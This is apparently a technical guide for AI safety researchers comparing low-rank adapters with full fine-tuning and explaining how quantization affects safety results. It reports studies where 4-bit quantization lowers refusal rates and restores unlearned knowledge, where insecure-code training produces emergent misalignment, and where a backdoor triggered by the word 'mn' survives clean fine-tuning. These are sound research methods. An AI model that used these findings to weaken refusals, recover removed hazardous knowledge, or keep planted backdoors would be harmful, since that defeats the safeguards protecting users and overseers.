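A comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning can mislead even when the ratio of their learning rates is right, because both rates may be too high. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained 400M-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 seeds per method in the main comparison. They began with conventional learning rates, 0.0002 for adapters and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, and on one of their two models the adapters scored 2.1 percentage points lower than full fine-tuning. When they searched for the best rate for each method, both were a quarter of the original values, so the ratio of ten held. Compared with these best rates, the original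 rates had reduced validation accuracy by 3.4 points for the adapter and only 0.2 for full fine-tuning. With both rates tuned, the adapter scored 0.4 points higher than full fine-tuning, and the two methods met the study's standard for equivalence.

Their adapters also used a different multiplier. Some software offers α/√r in place of α/r, which makes the multiplier 16 instead of 4 when α = 64 and r = 16. A learning rate from another study is only meaningful alongside that study's α, rank and scaling formula.

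### Which layers to adapt, and the batch size

Each layer of a language model has attention matrices and MLP matrices. The MLP matrices process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later studies did the same. Schulman's team found that this works clearly worse than adapting the MLP matrices. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters made no difference. This is probably because early fine-tuning mostly works through the layers with the most parameters, so an adapter that skips them doesn't behave like full fine-tuning.

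In mlsquare's reproduction, attention-only adapters again did worst, with a test loss of 1.855 compared with 1.846 for adapters on all layers. MLP-only adapters came between them at 1.849, but the training curves were too variable for that difference to mean much. Adapting all layers is the safe choice, and it uses little extra memory.

Adapters also do worse than full fine-tuning when batches are large. On 10,000 OpenThoughts 3 examples, Schulman's team found a gap in loss between the two methods that grew with the batch size, and raising the adapters' rank didn't close it. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank during training. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so a small group can use small batches without getting worse results.

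The learning rate needs to change with the batch size. When Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics problems, the best rate for plain LoRA rose from 0.0002 with batches of 16 to about 0.0011 with batches of 128. Accuracy was around 20% with both settings, but keeping the rate at 0.0002 with the larger batches gave 16%.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so few parameters

In reinforcement learning, Schulman's team found that even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH. They avoided Qwen models for this test because Qwen's pretraining data improves math performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added. In a larger run with Qwen3-8B on harder problems, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning had nearly identical learning curves.

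They had predicted this by counting information. The common methods, called policy gradient methods, give each answer a single score. The update is the direction that would make that answer more likely, multiplied by how much better the answer scored than the others for the same problem. The direction depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so all the information in the update about which answers are good comes from the score, and a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit.

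The MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. The model could learn at most one bit about the task from each answer, or 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number. Supervised training on the same amount of text could supply about one bit per token, which is a thousand times as much if each answer is a thousand tokens long.

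The argument assumes a single score per answer and an update of this form. A judge that scores answers from 0 to 100 could supply up to 6.7 bits per answer, and a method that gives feedback on every token could supply far more. The figure is an upper limit, since answers with identical scores contribute nothing. An adapter with enough capacity may still learn more slowly than the full model would.

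*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tests how far the capacity argument holds. Its method, TinyLoRA, fixes almost all of the adapter in advance and trains only a few numbers, which all the layers share. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised training reached 83%. This strongly supports the claim that reinforcement learning needs less capacity. However, Llama models needed more parameters than Qwen models for the same task, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. TinyLoRA saves little memory, since an ordinary rank-32 adapter adds only 1.4 GB.

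Other experiments have had mixed results. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* reports that a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning's reward curve over 500 steps on a 3B model. In kalomaze's experiments, rank 1 was enough for sorting names, but on putting scrambled sentences in order, adapters of rank 1 and 4 learned more slowly than those of rank 16 and 64. Those runs used the α/√r multiplier with the same α at every rank. By the averaging argument above, this makes the first steps at rank 64 about eight times as large as at rank 1, so some of the difference may come from the effective learning rate.

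*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most negative result. On a 1.5B reasoning model, a rank-1 adapter scored 40.5% on average, the same as the untrained model, while rank 32 scored 42.5% and full fine-tuning 44.9%. But every method in the main comparison used the same learning rate, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that on a model of the same kind, low-rank adapters could catch up with full fine-tuning, at least in short runs, once the learning rate was scaled appropriately.

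High ranks can be worse in reinforcement learning. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) compared ranks on Qwen3 8B and found accuracy of 79% at rank 1, 77% at rank 32, 73% at rank 64 and 5% at rank 128. The sweep used one seed and kept all other settings fixed, including the learning rate, so rank 128 may well work with different settings. The result is still a good reason for a small group to stay at rank 32 or below.

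### Newer variants

Researchers have proposed dozens of improvements to LoRA, but so far none has replaced it. Lee and colleagues compared nine variants with plain LoRA, tuning the learning rate for each method. On Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods scored within 0.84 percentage points of one another, and on models of up to 13B parameters, a smaller set differed by less than 2 points. The nine variants included LoFT, which adjusts the optimizer's averages to imitate full fine-tuning. Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2026) had reported in *LoFT* that this technique consistently beat standard LoRA-style methods.

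PiSSA, a variant that starts the adapter from the strongest directions in the original weight matrix instead of from zero, is a poor choice for reinforcement learning. Its accuracy fell to 0.2% in Yin and colleagues' test, and *The Path Not Taken* found that it often collapsed at high learning rates and gave no clear gain otherwise. DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately, did best in Yin and colleagues' 1.5B experiment at 46.6%, but at 7B it led plain LoRA by only 0.2 points.

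A way to carry learning rates over from adapters to full fine-tuning may be more useful. The theory in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) predicts that if matrix B starts random, matrix A starts at zero, and the multiplier is 1, the best learning rate changes with model width the same way as in full fine-tuning. A group could then use adapters to search for a learning rate with less compute, and use that rate in a few full runs.

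### Settings for a single-GPU study

These settings are a reasonable starting point for an 8B model and a few thousand examples. The learning rates assume the ordinary α/r multiplier.

| Setting | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 32 | 8 to 32 |
| α | 32 | 32 |
| Layers | all attention and MLP matrices | all attention and MLP matrices |
| Learning rates to try | 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 | 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 |
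| Batch size | 16 examples | 32 problems, 8 answers each |
| Schedule | falling to near zero | constant |
| Length | one pass, at most two | until the reward levels off |

The falling learning-rate schedule matters mostly at high rates. O'Neill and colleagues found that at 0.001 it beat a constant rate in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.045 nats, while at 0.0003 the two were about equal. They also found that after about two passes over the data, validation loss rose and the model became worse at following general instructions. In a safety study, a researcher could mistake that damage for an effect of the harmful data.

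Trying three learning rates costs about $3.50 at the earlier prices. The researcher should pick the rate with the lowest loss on held-out examples of the narrow task, because picking the one that produces the most misalignment would exaggerate the effect. All conditions, including the harmless control, can then use the same rate.

The most common way to get a false negative is to switch from full fine-tuning to an adapter and keep the old learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab warns in its documentation that people often do this and conclude that LoRA works poorly. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with batches of 64, plain LoRA on Gemma-3-1B reached 20.5% accuracy at its best learning rate and 13.2% at a tenth of that rate. A model that has learned less of its training task may also show weaker side effects, such as emergent misalignment.

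Too few updates can have the same result. One pass over 6,000 examples gives 375 updates with a batch size of 16 but only 23 with a batch size of 256, and B is still close to zero for many of those 23. Adapting only the attention matrices slows learning further, so it's worth checking which layers the software adapts by default.

A negative result can also mean that the sampling software failed to load the adapter and ran the original model instead. The researcher can check by comparing the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to one training example. If they are identical, the adapter is missing or never trained. If they differ but the held-out loss has barely fallen, the learning rate is the first thing to change.

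## Running and training models at reduced numerical precision

With a low-rank adapter, training the 8B model in the example takes 17.4 GB before activations, and the frozen weights take up 16 GB of that. Quantization shrinks them by storing each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. At 4 bits, the weights take about 4.5 GB. Rounding the weights also changes the model slightly, and on some safety tests the resulting difference is as large as the effects researchers are looking for.

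### How block-wise quantization works

A 16-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, some for the exponent and the rest for the digits. Language models mostly use bfloat16, which has 8 exponent bits and 7 digit bits, giving it a very wide range but only two or three significant figures. The older float16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 digit bits, so it is more precise over a smaller range.

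Four bits can represent only 16 values, so those values have to match the size of the weights. Block-wise quantization splits each weight matrix into short blocks and gives each block its own scale. If weights are stored as whole numbers from −7 to 7, the scale is the block's largest absolute weight divided by 7. For a block whose largest absolute weight is 0.70, the scale is 0.10. The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result and stores it. To use the weight later, it multiplies the stored number by the scale.

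| Weight | Weight ÷ 0.10 | Stored | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

The error is at most half the scale, which is 0.05 in this block. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, the scale is 0.0055, and the error stays below 0.003.

A single large weight makes the whole block less accurate. If the −0.70 were −2.80, the scale would be 0.40, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would round to zero. Smaller blocks reduce this error but need more scales. A common arrangement gives each block of 64 weights a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, which brings a "4-bit" model to 4.5 bits per weight.

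Two widely used methods, AWQ and GPTQ, improve on plain rounding by running sample text through the model. AWQ uses the activations to find the most important weights and rescales them to reduce their error, while GPTQ adjusts the weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors. The program llama.cpp, popular for running models on laptops, has its own formats, such as Q4_K_M.

### What each format saves

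AWQ and GPTQ quantize only the weights, which the GPU reads at 4 bits and converts back to 16 bits just before multiplying. This helps most when the GPU generates few answers at once, because reading the weights is then the bottleneck. An H100 reads the 4.5 GB of 4-bit weights in an 8B model in 1.3 milliseconds, so its limit for a single answer is about 740 tokens per second, up from about 210 with 16-bit weights. The amount of arithmetic doesn't change, so the gain disappears in large batches.

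If the weights and activations are both in eight-bit floating point (FP8), an H100 can multiply them directly at twice its 16-bit speed. This can nearly halve the time to process long prompts and large batches. FP8 weights also take half the memory of 16-bit weights.

The newer 4-bit floating-point formats have one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. *BATQuant* (2026) lists the positive values as 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. They are closer together near zero, where most weights are. In MXFP4, each block of 32 values shares a scale that must be a power of two, for a total of 4.25 bits per value. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a more precise scale, for a total of 4.5 bits. According to *SharQ* (2026), the finer scale lets each block use the full range up to 6, and the smaller blocks reduce the damage from outliers. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and the RTX 5090,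 can multiply numbers in both formats directly. An H100 can't, so on that chip the formats save memory and the time spent reading from it, but don't speed up the arithmetic.

Quantizing the KV cache frees memory for more or longer answers. With an 8-bit cache for Llama 3 8B, an H100 can hold nearly a hundred texts of 10,000 tokens instead of fewer than fifty. At 4 bits, accuracy depends heavily on the quantization method. When Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested two 4-bit methods on a 1.5B reasoning model in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, one lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points and the other by 46.

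### QLoRA and what came after it

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced training adapters on a quantized model. The model is frozen in 4 bits, and 16-bit adapters are trained on top of it. At each layer, the GPU converts the weights to 16 bits for the forward and backward passes, then discards the converted copy. This reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65B model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, and matched 16-bit fine-tuning on the paper's benchmarks.

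QLoRA combined three ways of saving memory. Its number format, NF4, spaces its 16 values so that about the same number of weights round to each. A model's weights roughly follow a bell curve, so evenly spaced values would leave some almost unused. Each block of 64 weights also shares a 32-bit scale, which adds 0.5 bits per weight. "Double quantization" stores the scales themselves in 8 bits, which reduces this to 0.127 bits and saves about 3 GB on a 65B model. Finally, a paged optimizer moves its running averages to the computer's main memory when the GPU runs out of space, and brings them back for the update.

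QLoRA is now largely unnecessary for models of up to about 8B, because ordinary adapters on 16-bit weights fit on a 24 GB card. Paging also matters less at that size, because the optimizer averages for a rank-32 adapter take up only 0.7 GB. Larger models still need the frozen 4-bit weights. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used 4-bit weights to train Llama models of up to 405B on a single node of eight H100s. The largest model's 16-bit weights would take 810 GB, more than the node's 640 GB.

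Their study is also a good test of whether reduced precision affects a safety result. They used a lie detector to choose which of a model's answers went to a more careful labeler, trained the model on the labels, and then measured how often it lied undetected. On a 70B model, the rates with 4-bit and 16-bit frozen weights agreed within the error bars.

### What fits on one card

The table below shows the largest of four common model sizes (8B, 14B, 32B and 70B) that fits on each card, estimated from the arithmetic above. The estimates for running a model leave at least 15% of the card's memory free for the KV cache and software. Those for training assume a rank-32 adapter on all layers, gradient checkpointing, and about 2,000 tokens processed at a time.

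| Card | Run at 16 bits | Run at 8 bits | Run at 4 bits | Train adapter, 16-bit weights | Train adapter, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 8B | 14B | 32B | 8B | 14B |
| 48 GB | 14B | 32B | 70B | 14B | 32B |
| 80 GB | 32B | 32B | 70B | 32B | 70B |

Some of these models fit with little memory to spare. A 4-bit 70B model leaves about 8 GB free on a 48 GB card, enough for the cache of roughly fifty 500-token conversations. Training an adapter on a 16-bit 32B model takes about 74 GB of an 80 GB card. Dettmers and colleagues trained models one size larger than those in the last column, 33B on 24 GB and 65B on 48 GB, but they needed the paged optimizer. DeepSeek-V3.1 takes about 380 GB at 4.5 bits, so it needs most of an eight-GPU node.

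### Refusals

Quantized models usually score about the same as the originals on general benchmarks, but they may refuse fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format, using models of up to about 7B parameters. In nine of them, a measure of text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models. The llama.cpp formats with 4 or more bits changed the refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points, as scored by a language model.

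The direction of the change can also differ between models. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit copies of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On 400 jailbreak prompts, written to trick a model into helping with harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on those prompts, but when Kaya used a different set of harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 4 bits.

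Kaya then added random errors of the same size to the weights, and on average they had almost no effect. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors shifted both models in the opposite direction. The shifts therefore depend on the specific errors a method makes in a given model, and can't be predicted from the number of bits alone. Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either model.

The scoring method can exaggerate the effect of quantization. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In a keyword search, the refusal rate was 4.7 percentage points lower at 4 bits. After using human labels to correct for errors, they estimated that harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points. Some of the answers that the search didn't count as refusals were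 harmless, and others were refusals that the keywords had missed.

Using 8 bits is safer but doesn't rule out a shift. None of the 8-bit changes in Kaya's study was significant after correcting for multiple tests, but one of the eight models in the study by Abbas and colleagues refused 12 percentage points more often at 8 bits. They also found that answers depended on how questions were batched under LLM.int8(), a popular 8-bit method that rounds activations as well as weights. Regrouping the questions changed up to 6.4% of answers, about as many as quantization itself did, compared with at most 0.4% under NF4, which leaves activations at 16 bits.

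### Calibration and long reasoning

A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Quantization tends to have little effect on this error. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) found the effect generally minor at 4 and 8 bits, and Abbas and colleagues found that quantization did not consistently raise or lower the error across 80 comparisons. The largest increase Abbas and colleagues found, 0.154, came from a 135M-parameter model that could barely do the task. Quantization had cut its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%, and the increase disappeared once they corrected for that shift.

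Quantization can worsen small models' calibration on multiple-choice questions. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), the calibration error of a 0.6B model rose from 0.182 at 16 bits to 0.332 at 4 bits, and that of a 1.7B model rose from 0.240 to 0.284. Averaging each answer over four orderings of the options reduced both 4-bit errors to below 0.09. Researchers who rely on small models' confidence should therefore vary the order of the options before attributing poor calibration to quantization.

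Long reasoning gives rounding errors more chances to change an answer. Liu and colleagues found that 4-bit weights lowered reasoning models' accuracy by around one point, while 3-bit weights lowered it much more. Accuracy fell up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on grade-school ones. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found that quantizing a 1.5B model to 3 bits with AWQ reduced its accuracy on a set of math problems from 85.6% to 47.0% and increased its average reasoning length from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 52% of the wrong answers, the model had found the right solution in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

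The 3-bit model used less memory but generated 4.5 times as much text. Rounding had the largest effect where the original 16-bit model was already unsure of the next token, often at words such as "wait" and "but" that start a new line of reasoning. Researchers who study hesitation or changes of mind in a model's reasoning could easily mistake this effect of rounding for a property of the original model. With 4-bit weights, both accuracy and length stayed close to the original.

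### Probes and internal features

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is a lie, from a model's activations. Probes seem to work well on quantized models. In the lie-detector study, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that 4-bit weights didn't affect the probes' accuracy in the 8B or 70B model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports near-perfect probes on 4-bit models but includes no tests of the same models at 16 bits.

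Moving an interpretability tool from a 16-bit model to its quantized copy is riskier. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features that people can often interpret. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activity correlated above 0.9 with its activity in the 16-bit model on the same text. In Gemma-2-2B, 99% of features survived at 8 bits, 51% at 6 and 12% at 4. Duan used plain rounding with one scale for each row of weights, so block-wise methods probably do less damage. At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, even though 19% of the features did not survive.

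*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) found that a linear classifier could tell 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit activations apart almost perfectly in most layers. A probe trained on honest answers collected at 16 bits and deceptive ones collected at 4 bits can therefore learn to detect the precision instead of the deception.

### Quantization can undo unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private data or instructions for making weapons, without retraining it from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that quantizing the model can restore much of this knowledge. With unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities, models kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

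In one test, a model had learned the text of the Harry Potter books. Its score for reproducing passages fell from 99.8 to 13.0 after unlearning. Quantizing the unlearned model to 8 bits barely changed the score, to 12.4, but quantizing it to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6.

This happens because unlearning usually changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose it moves the weight of 0.12 in the earlier example to 0.14. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.10, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to different values, and most of the change remains. The 4-bit unlearned model is therefore close to a 4-bit copy of the original.

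Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, makes larger changes, but only in the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Combined with the method from the Harry Potter example, SURE reduced the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. But combined with another method, it lowered the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2, and the results depend heavily on the settings.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the unlearning changes in a low-rank adapter and merges it into the weights before quantizing. This preserved more of the forgetting at 4 bits than full fine-tuning did. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method resisted recovery at 4 and 8 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge. These results are encouraging, but anyone who claims to have removed knowledge from an open-weight model should test it at 4 bits, because users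 are likely to run it that way.

The same rounding could erase a flaw trained into a model organism, especially after full fine-tuning with a low learning rate. Researchers can avoid this by training an adapter on a model that is already in 4 bits and keeping the adapter as a separate 16-bit file, so that the trained weights aren't rounded afterward.

### Checks before trusting a quantized result

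All conditions in a study, including the control, should use the same precision, quantization method and software. Otherwise, a difference between conditions may come from the rounding. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), for example, ran all five of its models in float16. Some risk remains, because the same method can affect two models differently.

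A quick way to catch a broken model is to take some answers written by the 16-bit model and compare the probabilities that the 16-bit and quantized versions assign to each token. In Kaya's study, GPTQ failed on Qwen2.5-3B and made the average token about 11,000 times less probable. But this test can miss changes in behavior. When Kaya applied half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, token probabilities fell by only 0.5% on average, while the share of jailbreak prompts the model complied with fell by 5.8 percentage points.

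The more important check is to repeat part of the study at 16 bits, using the same prompts and judge. Individual answers will differ even if quantization has no overall effect. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. The researcher should therefore count the changes in each direction. If b prompts changed from refusal to compliance and c changed the other way, the shift is significant at the 5% level when

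(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) > 3.84

For Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits, 54 prompts changed toward refusal and 13 toward compliance, which gives a McNemar test statistic of 25. If 20 had changed one way and 15 the other, the statistic would be 0.7, well within the range expected by chance.

Kaya's 400 prompts gave a margin of error of about 4 points, so running this check on a few dozen prompts would reveal only very large shifts. The subset should include every condition, because quantization can change the gap between a fine-tuned model and its control. For a 70B model, the 16-bit weights fit on two H100s, which cost about $7 an hour at the price given earlier.

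## Whether adapter training gives the same safety results as full fine-tuning

Adapters can nearly match full fine-tuning's loss on the training task. But two models with the same loss can answer unrelated questions differently, and safety studies often measure those answers. In some direct comparisons, the safety effect appeared with one method and not the other.

### Insecure code and medical advice

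In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with a rank-32 adapter and once with full fine-tuning. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same prompt format, batch size and number of steps (750). They then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, sampled 800 answers, and scored them with a judge running on their own hardware. They repeated the experiment with secure code and with good and harmful medical advice.

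| Training data | Misaligned answers, adapter | Misaligned answers, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Harmful medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Training on insecure code produced clear emergent misalignment only with an adapter, while training on medical advice produced it with both an adapter and full fine-tuning. The code results are averages over four seeds, but the medical results come from one.

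The adapter's effect also depended on the seed. Of the five adapter models trained on insecure code, including one from an earlier run, four gave 2.9% to 5.5% misaligned answers. The other gave 0.1%, the same as its control. All five fully fine-tuned models stayed below 1%.

The adapter runs used a single GB10, the chip in NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer, while full fine-tuning used eight H100s. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of a 32B model needs 512 GB of memory before activations. Most small groups could therefore run only the adapter part of this experiment, and they could not tell from their results that full fine-tuning gives a different answer.

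Different learning rates probably don't explain the gap between adapter training and full fine-tuning. The main comparison used a learning rate of 0.00001 for the adapter and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, and it also used different training software for each. Drake and Eberstadt later trained an adapter with the full fine-tuning software at 0.00002, and 3.5% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with 0.1% for full fine-tuning with the same seed. They also tried five recipes for full fine-tuning, with learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.00005, and the worst gave 7 misaligned answers out of 800.

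A bigger complication is that the fully fine-tuned models often answered the questions with code, which this scoring doesn't count as misaligned. Under the main recipe, only 87 of 800 answers were coherent prose. Among coherent prose answers, the misalignment rate was 6.6% for a rank-32 adapter, 1.6% for full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, and about 3% at 0.000003. The gap remains but is smaller than in the headline figures.

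Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model family. A single-seed comparison on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also found a higher rate of misaligned answers with the adapter (16 out of 400) than with full fine-tuning (1 out of 160). In the 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models, insecure code produced at most about 2% misaligned answers at any adapter rank, so there was little effect to compare between the two methods.

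### Distance and capacity

Drake and Eberstadt call their explanation "representational distance × capacity". They propose that the model already has a general tendency toward misbehavior, and that strengthening it also makes insecure code more likely. Insecure code contains no stated bad intent, so it is far from that tendency. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. A low-rank adapter has less capacity, so strengthening the general tendency is the easier way to lower the loss. Harmful medical advice is close to the general tendency, so both methods strengthen that tendency.

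To test this, they computed the average difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Before fine-tuning, pushing the activations in that direction tended to lower the loss on insecure code. After full fine-tuning, it barely changed the loss, as expected if the model had found another way to do the task. The explanation also correctly predicted that adapters trained on medical advice would become misaligned.

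Misalignment also fell as the adapter's rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. But at a learning rate of 0.000003, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and gave no misaligned answers, while 5.1% of the rank-64 adapter's answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the pattern to rank and learning rate together.

If capacity is the cause, the limit must be on the kinds of weight change an adapter can make rather than on how many examples it can store. A rank-32 adapter has far more parameters than the 6,000 examples have tokens, and the rank-32 adapters reached a lower training loss than full fine-tuning, about 0.14 compared with 0.21. The distance half of the explanation is even weaker, because Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of distance barely separates medical advice from code.

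### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change weight matrices in visibly different ways, even when they reach the same accuracy. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction v in the layer's input and writes one direction u to the layer's output. The singular value σ is the piece's strength, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The output directions are all perpendicular to one another.

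To test for a structural change, the researcher decomposes the matrix before and after fine-tuning, then compares each of the fine-tuned matrix's ten strongest output directions with every original direction. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A direction is an intruder dimension if its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold. A direction can have low similarity to every original direction because it can be a mixture of many of them. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 directions has a similarity of only 1/64 with each.

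Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B after training with adapters of rank up to at least 256, but almost none after full fine-tuning. They also found none with a rank-2,048 adapter trained on math. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) attribute the difference to a threshold set by the original weights. A new direction becomes one of the strongest only if the update in that direction passes this threshold, and full fine-tuning spreads its changes too widely to pass it in any layer.

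Intruder dimensions make a model forget some of what it learned in pretraining. In a model trained on math with a rank-256 adapter, Shuttleworth's team cut the strongest intruder dimension in each weight matrix to 30% of its strength. This reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Models trained with adapters usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned models, but they forgot more at high learning rates and when the team trained a model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next.

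These experiments show that adapter training and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy while changing the rest of the model differently. They measured forgetting rather than misalignment, so they don't show that intruder dimensions caused the gap on insecure code.

### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) tested whether ordinary training on clean data removes backdoors. They planted backdoors in three language models, so that any text containing the meaningless word "mn" received a label chosen by the attacker. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples from three classification tasks: film reviews (SST-2), product reviews (CR) and grammatical acceptability (CoLA). The table shows how often the trigger still worked afterward.

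| Model | Task | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 99.7% | 77.6% |
| BERT | CR | 92.6% | 43.2% |
| BERT | CoLA | 100% | 99.6% |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 99.7% | 13.8% |
| RoBERTa | CR | 99.9% | 46.1% |
| RoBERTa | CoLA | 100% | 99.9% |
| LLaMA | SST-2 | 100% | 33.7% |
| LLaMA | CR | 100% | 99.6% |
| LLaMA | CoLA | 100% | 100% |

Adapter training almost never removed the backdoor. Full fine-tuning often weakened it, but failed on CoLA with every model and on CR with LLaMA. A researcher who tests only adapters could easily overestimate how well a backdoor survives later training.

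Luong and Chen argue that low rank isn't the main obstacle to removing a backdoor with an adapter. The adapters' changes were much weaker than the strongest directions in the original weights and only partly matched what the clean task required. When Luong and Chen scaled up a trained adapter's contribution, the backdoor kept working until the multiplier passed a threshold, then failed abruptly. Very large multipliers also reduced accuracy on clean text. Luong and Chen's modified adapter, RoRA, strengthens the update and steers it away from the original directions. With BERT on SST-2, RoRA reduced the trigger's success rate from 99.7% to 7.5% without lowering clean accuracy, so an adapter can remove a backdoor if it is trained differently.

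### Comparisons that changed after tuning

Some apparent differences between adapter training and full fine-tuning come from poorly chosen learning rates. Alderete and colleagues compared the two methods by training prompt-safety classifiers. They had decided beforehand to call the methods equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lay entirely within 2 percentage points of zero. At conventional learning rates, the interval ran from 1.2 to 3.0 points in favor of full fine-tuning, which crossed the 2-point margin and made the result inconclusive. After they tuned both learning rates, the interval ran from 0 to 0.75 points in favor of the adapter, which met the standard for equivalence.

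The equivalence was shown only for accuracy on prompts from the same dataset as the training data. At the original rates, the adapter models also wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, compared with 27.1% for full fine-tuning. The test with tuned rates didn't include those prompts.

Research on subliminal learning shows that tuning can remove part of the difference between adapter training and full fine-tuning. In these experiments, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes picks up the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at middle LoRA ranks, weaker at low and high ranks, and absent under full fine-tuning.

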